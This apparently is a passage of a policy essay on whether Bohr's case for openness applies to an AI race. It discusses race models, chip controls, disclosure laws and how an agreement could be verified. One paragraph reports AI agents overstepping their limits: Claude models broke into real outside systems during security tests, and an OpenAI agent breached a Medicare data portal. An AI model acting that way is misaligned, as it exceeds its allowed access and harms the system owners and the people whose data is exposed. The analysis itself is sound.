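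Chips limit how many copies of a model someone can run at once. Supporters can argue that this makes open weights less dangerous than they look, since a criminal with two desktops faces companies with data centres. This is true of attacks that need a lot of computing, but a few copies may be enough to find a flaw in one bank's systems. In general, restricting chips can help a government control who trains a model, but it gives the government little control over what people do with the model after its release.

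Chips also may not stay scarce enough to be a useful means of control. Prospectors had found plenty of uranium by the 1950s, and engineers keep improving chips and finding ways to train models with fewer of them. Political agreement would also be difficult. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not think a similar plan for AI is fair. Only denying chips to rivals is closer to the old atomic monopoly than to international control. The United States would probably have to accept limits on its own data centres to get China's agreement.

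### Which differences have aged

In March 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed ways AI differs from early nuclear technology. Several items on the list look different at the end of 2026.

| Difference noted in 2021 | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology | Still true, though governments now treat AI models as a matter of national rivalry |
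| AI knowledge is public and international | Partly out of date, because leading companies keep their methods and best weights secret |
| AI is already important to the economy, and the barriers to entry are lower | Truer than before for using models, but less true for training the best ones |
| The risk of AI accidents seems subtle or fantastic | Largely out of date |
| AI accidents are harder to prevent than nuclear ones | Still true |
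| AI developments are harder to verify | Still true, though chips may help with training |
| There has been no visible disaster like Hiroshima | Still true, though attackers have begun to use open models |
| Today's great powers are less opposed than the United States and the Soviet Union were | Looks too optimistic |
| Today's great powers know more about each other | Probably still true, but the exchange of information has declined |

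The most striking change is in how people see the risks. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for "pacing" AI development in September 2026, and that Zuckerberg did not join them. Hatz wrote in 2025 that the world lacked the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that Hiroshima had produced about the bomb. It still does, but fear of AI accidents is no longer fringe. Supporters of open models can reply that alarm is a poor guide to policy, and that companies with a commercial interest in closed models have a motive to encourage it. Both points are fair, although companies that publish models have commercial interests too.

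Secrecy at the leading companies has brought AI closer to the conditions Bohr criticized. In 2021 a researcher could still learn from published papers how developers had built most of the best models. Supporters see open weights as a remedy, and for academic research they partly are. But outsiders learn nothing from an older open model about the stronger models a company keeps private.

Hatz's review also groups Bohr's appeals with the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan as proposals for nations to surrender atomic technology to an international organization, but Bohr would have left the plants with the countries that owned them. The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report is therefore a better precedent for an international monopoly on computing power than Bohr's proposal is.

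Private companies are still as important as ever, and they are the biggest obstacle to following Bohr's advice today. Bohr had to persuade only two leaders, because their governments owned the secrets. A president who accepted Bohr's argument as applied to AI would still need a law, or the companies' consent, before showing their laboratories to another country. Supporters of open models can call this an advantage, because a company can publish a model without waiting for political leaders to agree. But a company such as Meta can open only what it owns, and it cannot show another country its own government's military preparations.

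## Would knowing a rival's progress make an AI race safer?

Bohr thought governments race partly because they cannot see what their rivals are doing, and that openness would calm them. His claim matters again because the leading AI companies now keep much of their work secret. Since 2013, several researchers have tested it with mathematical models of technology races. In some of these models, rivals who know each other's progress take more risks than rivals who don't.

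Whether openness makes an AI race safer depends largely on what rivals learn about each other. A developer or government can disclose its capability, meaning how good its AI is and how soon it will improve. It can also disclose how it makes its AI safe, or what it intends to do, such as whether it would slow down if others did. The early models of AI races deal only with capability.

### A model in which information adds to the danger

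*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

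A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff would be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

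s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The other team's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. With enmity of 1, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.2 or lower, the leader could choose complete safety.

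Public information is therefore dangerous when the teams are close in capability. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams expect to win and take more care. Weak teams take large risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster. The "range" is the gap in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams, and the larger it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

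| Enmity | Range | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case, but it is not a useful policy. It fairly described AI research in 2013, since nobody knew how hard the problem was, but companies now measure their own progress closely. The realistic choice is between the last two columns, where sharing information raises the danger in two rows, lowers it in one and makes no difference in the other. The paper's abstract states the case against information more strongly than this.

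The number of teams also matters. With an enmity of 1 and a range of 2, having five teams raises the chance of disaster under public information from 42 to 67 per cent, because the top two teams are more likely to be close.

### What luck changes

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Even a tiny lead decides the race, so close rivals gain a great deal from giving up a little safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, its chance of winning is

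exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows, the model approaches the earlier one.

In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and a range of 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.2 ahead wins about 77 per cent of the time. Disclosing capability therefore helps unless fairly small leads usually decide the race. They also found that states take less care when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, since each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This case is closer to AI, where many developers run powerful models.

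It is hard to say how much a lead matters in the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected leads to matter less in the early stages of research, when nobody knows what will work, and they wrote when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has been much faster and steadier, which suggests that a lead now matters more. But rivals have repeatedly caught up with the best models within months, so finishing slightly ahead may not bring a lasting advantage. If a single breakthrough did bring a permanent advantage, publishing how close the rivals are would be much more dangerous.

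The same authors illustrated their model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An honest count might have prevented much of this buildup. With Sputnik, however, disclosure sped up the race, because the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated that it was slightly ahead and the Americans worked faster in response. The authors also cite South Africa's secret bomb program, which set off no race, but South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbor to race against. A few cases chosen to fit a model are weak evidence for it, and these are better evidence of how fast states built weapons than of how much safety they gave up.

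Both models leave out the kind of mistake American planners made in the missile case in 1957. The models assume that a team that cannot see its rival still has a correct idea of how strong rivals tend to be, but Bohr worried about governments that were wrong about each other. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to look into a bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to help had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

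### If disclosure lowers enmity

Both models also fix the level of enmity before the race starts, whereas Bohr's main hope was that openness would reduce it. Armstrong and colleagues partly agreed with him. They recommended building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and noted that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements. But they did not include the effect of openness on enmity in their calculations.

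Their formulas allow a rough test. If two teams have enmity of 1 and a range of 2, and each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If the teams disclose their capabilities and enmity stays the same, the chance rises to 42 per cent, but if disclosure also halves enmity, it falls to 23 per cent. Disclosure lowers the risk only if it brings enmity below about 0.76. With a range of 4, enmity would have to fall below about 0.34.

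Bohr could therefore be right even within the model that seems to refute him, provided that openness reduces hostility enough. Nobody has measured whether it does. The Soviet openings of the late 1980s suggest that it can, but Gorbachev had already decided to improve relations. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses another model and finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. This suggests that hostility matters at least as much as information.

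### When rivals can respond to what they see

In the models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each side chooses its level of safety only once, whereas Bohr had in mind governments that would keep watching one another and adjusting. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh are closer to Bohr's idea.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. Each advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow. If firms learn of a rival's stop only after a long delay, a firm that stops falls behind while the danger continues. Both may then race until the disaster happens, although each would have preferred that they stop together.

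But faster news does not always help. If each firm suspects that its rival may never stop, quick news means it loses little by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Two willing firms could still stop together if the news took more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, and they would have reason to stop if it took less than about 0.56. In between, they always race to disaster. A small improvement in transparency between rivals who distrust each other could therefore do harm, which is an argument for Bohr's preference for a large move to openness all at once.

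The second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers firms that can slow down or speed up while safety research advances at a steady rate. The paper calls it "pacing" when firms advance no faster than safety research. Each firm sees a rival's model only when the rival releases it. If safety research moves at half the speed of all-out development and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead over a pacing rival worth three months of all-out work before the rival can react.

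When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race whether or not they can see each other's progress, and when it is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace even if their models are hidden. In the middle range, they can keep to a safe pace only if rivals see a new model after a short delay. These firms would benefit from revealing their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company. Of the theoretical models, this one best supports Bohr, because information lets each side hold back without fearing that the other is secretly pulling ahead, as he wanted. But it assumes that a hidden AI model can do no damage until its owner releases it, which the events of 2026 make doubtful.

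### What developers disclose in practice

Developers usually publish a safety report with a major model, describing what it can do and how it behaved in tests. In 2026 they also published more about their failures. By 16 October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. These disclosures are valuable because they embarrass the companies that make them, but those companies mostly decide what to include and when. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not learn of it until September.

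California and the European Union now require some disclosure from AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission of those models, assess their risks and report serious incidents.

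California's rule on internal models is the most relevant to the second Fudenberg and Koh paper, because it covers systems that the public has not seen. But the summaries go to a state office, not to rival companies, so a competitor cannot use them to check that others are holding back. A regulator could check for everyone if it had the staff and the power to act. Neither law gives China and the United States any information about each other's models, and Bohr wanted rival countries to have that kind of mutual access.

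AI companies may also be waiting longer between building a model and showing it. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That could protect the public from misuse, but it would also leave rivals guessing how far ahead each company is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. If so, secrecy and racing reinforce each other, much as Bohr thought they did with the bomb.

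The speed of AI progress is a further problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At that pace, a developer may have replaced a model by the time a regulator reads about it.

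### Safety methods and intentions

Developers could share safety methods without revealing how close the race is, so Armstrong and colleagues' objection does not apply. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster progress in safety makes it easier for firms to keep to a safe pace, although it never rules out a race. Sharing safety methods still carries some risk. Hatz notes that in Stafford and colleagues' model, investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

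Sharing safety methods may also reveal other secrets. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that simple methods were easier to pass on, while complex ones needed close technical work and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI developers could therefore start by sharing simple things, such as test procedures and accounts of failures, before they trust one another very much.

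Announced intentions are hard to check. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President Vance asking whether China would "not take a pause". All three remarks were conditional on what others would do. Bohr's first question to Stalin was meant to draw out a statement of this kind, which would have been only a beginning.

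A recent experiment suggests that people respond to what a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a game where a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. After seeing a rival make an unsafe choice, a player's odds of making one nearly doubled. Players who had fallen behind were also more inclined to take risks, though that effect was less certain.

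These results partly support Bohr's case and partly weaken it. Players who saw a rival behave safely were more likely to switch to safe play, but learning that they were behind tempted them to take risks. Both findings come from a later search through the data, after the planned tests found no effect of higher risk or of personal attitudes to risk. Everyone could see the rival's moves, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have behaved without that information. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others as well.

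### Checking an agreement between states

None of the models of capability includes a treaty, and Emery-Xu and colleagues named agreements and voluntary disclosure as subjects for later work. This is a large omission from Bohr's point of view, because he wanted information to make agreements possible. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with computing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a "compute threshold", an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to verify all computing above that threshold. The study covers specialized AI chips and does not settle whether ordinary consumer chips could be used to cheat.

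Some of the tools are under development. The researchers who quoted Vance propose recording the data that flows in and out of an AI data centre, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. This would give raw evidence of how a country uses its declared computers, but it would not find undeclared ones. The Soviet proposal of June 1947 for periodic inspections had a similar gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that checks built into hardware are feasible in principle but unevenly developed.

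Software is harder to check than warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that other experts could repeat, but there is no comparable way to detect whether an AI system will cause harm. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, adds that outsiders may be unable to see an important advance inside a small data centre.

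Pruet and colleagues also explain why governments might fear inspection. A state that expects its rival to gain a sudden, decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. Uncertainty can create that expectation, but so can accurate news that the rival is about to succeed. Better information can also make a government overconfident or expose weaknesses in its rival's defenses, which is the transparency–security trade-off again. The case for disclosure is stronger if AI improves gradually, because a state that is behind then has time to respond without force.

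An agreement may also become harder to keep over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modeled a pause in AI development between two rival powers and found that they can sustain it when each gains at least as much from cooperating as it loses from the monitoring needed to deter cheating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so each month a secret project could need less time to reach the level at which AI was paused, and the other side would have less time to react. In one example, the pause is sustainable only until month 18.9. The planners of 1946 hoped for about a year's warning if a country seized its atomic plants, and they could expect to keep that warning time as long as bombs stayed slow to make. Under an AI agreement, the two powers would also have to limit the growth of computing power or keep improving their inspections.
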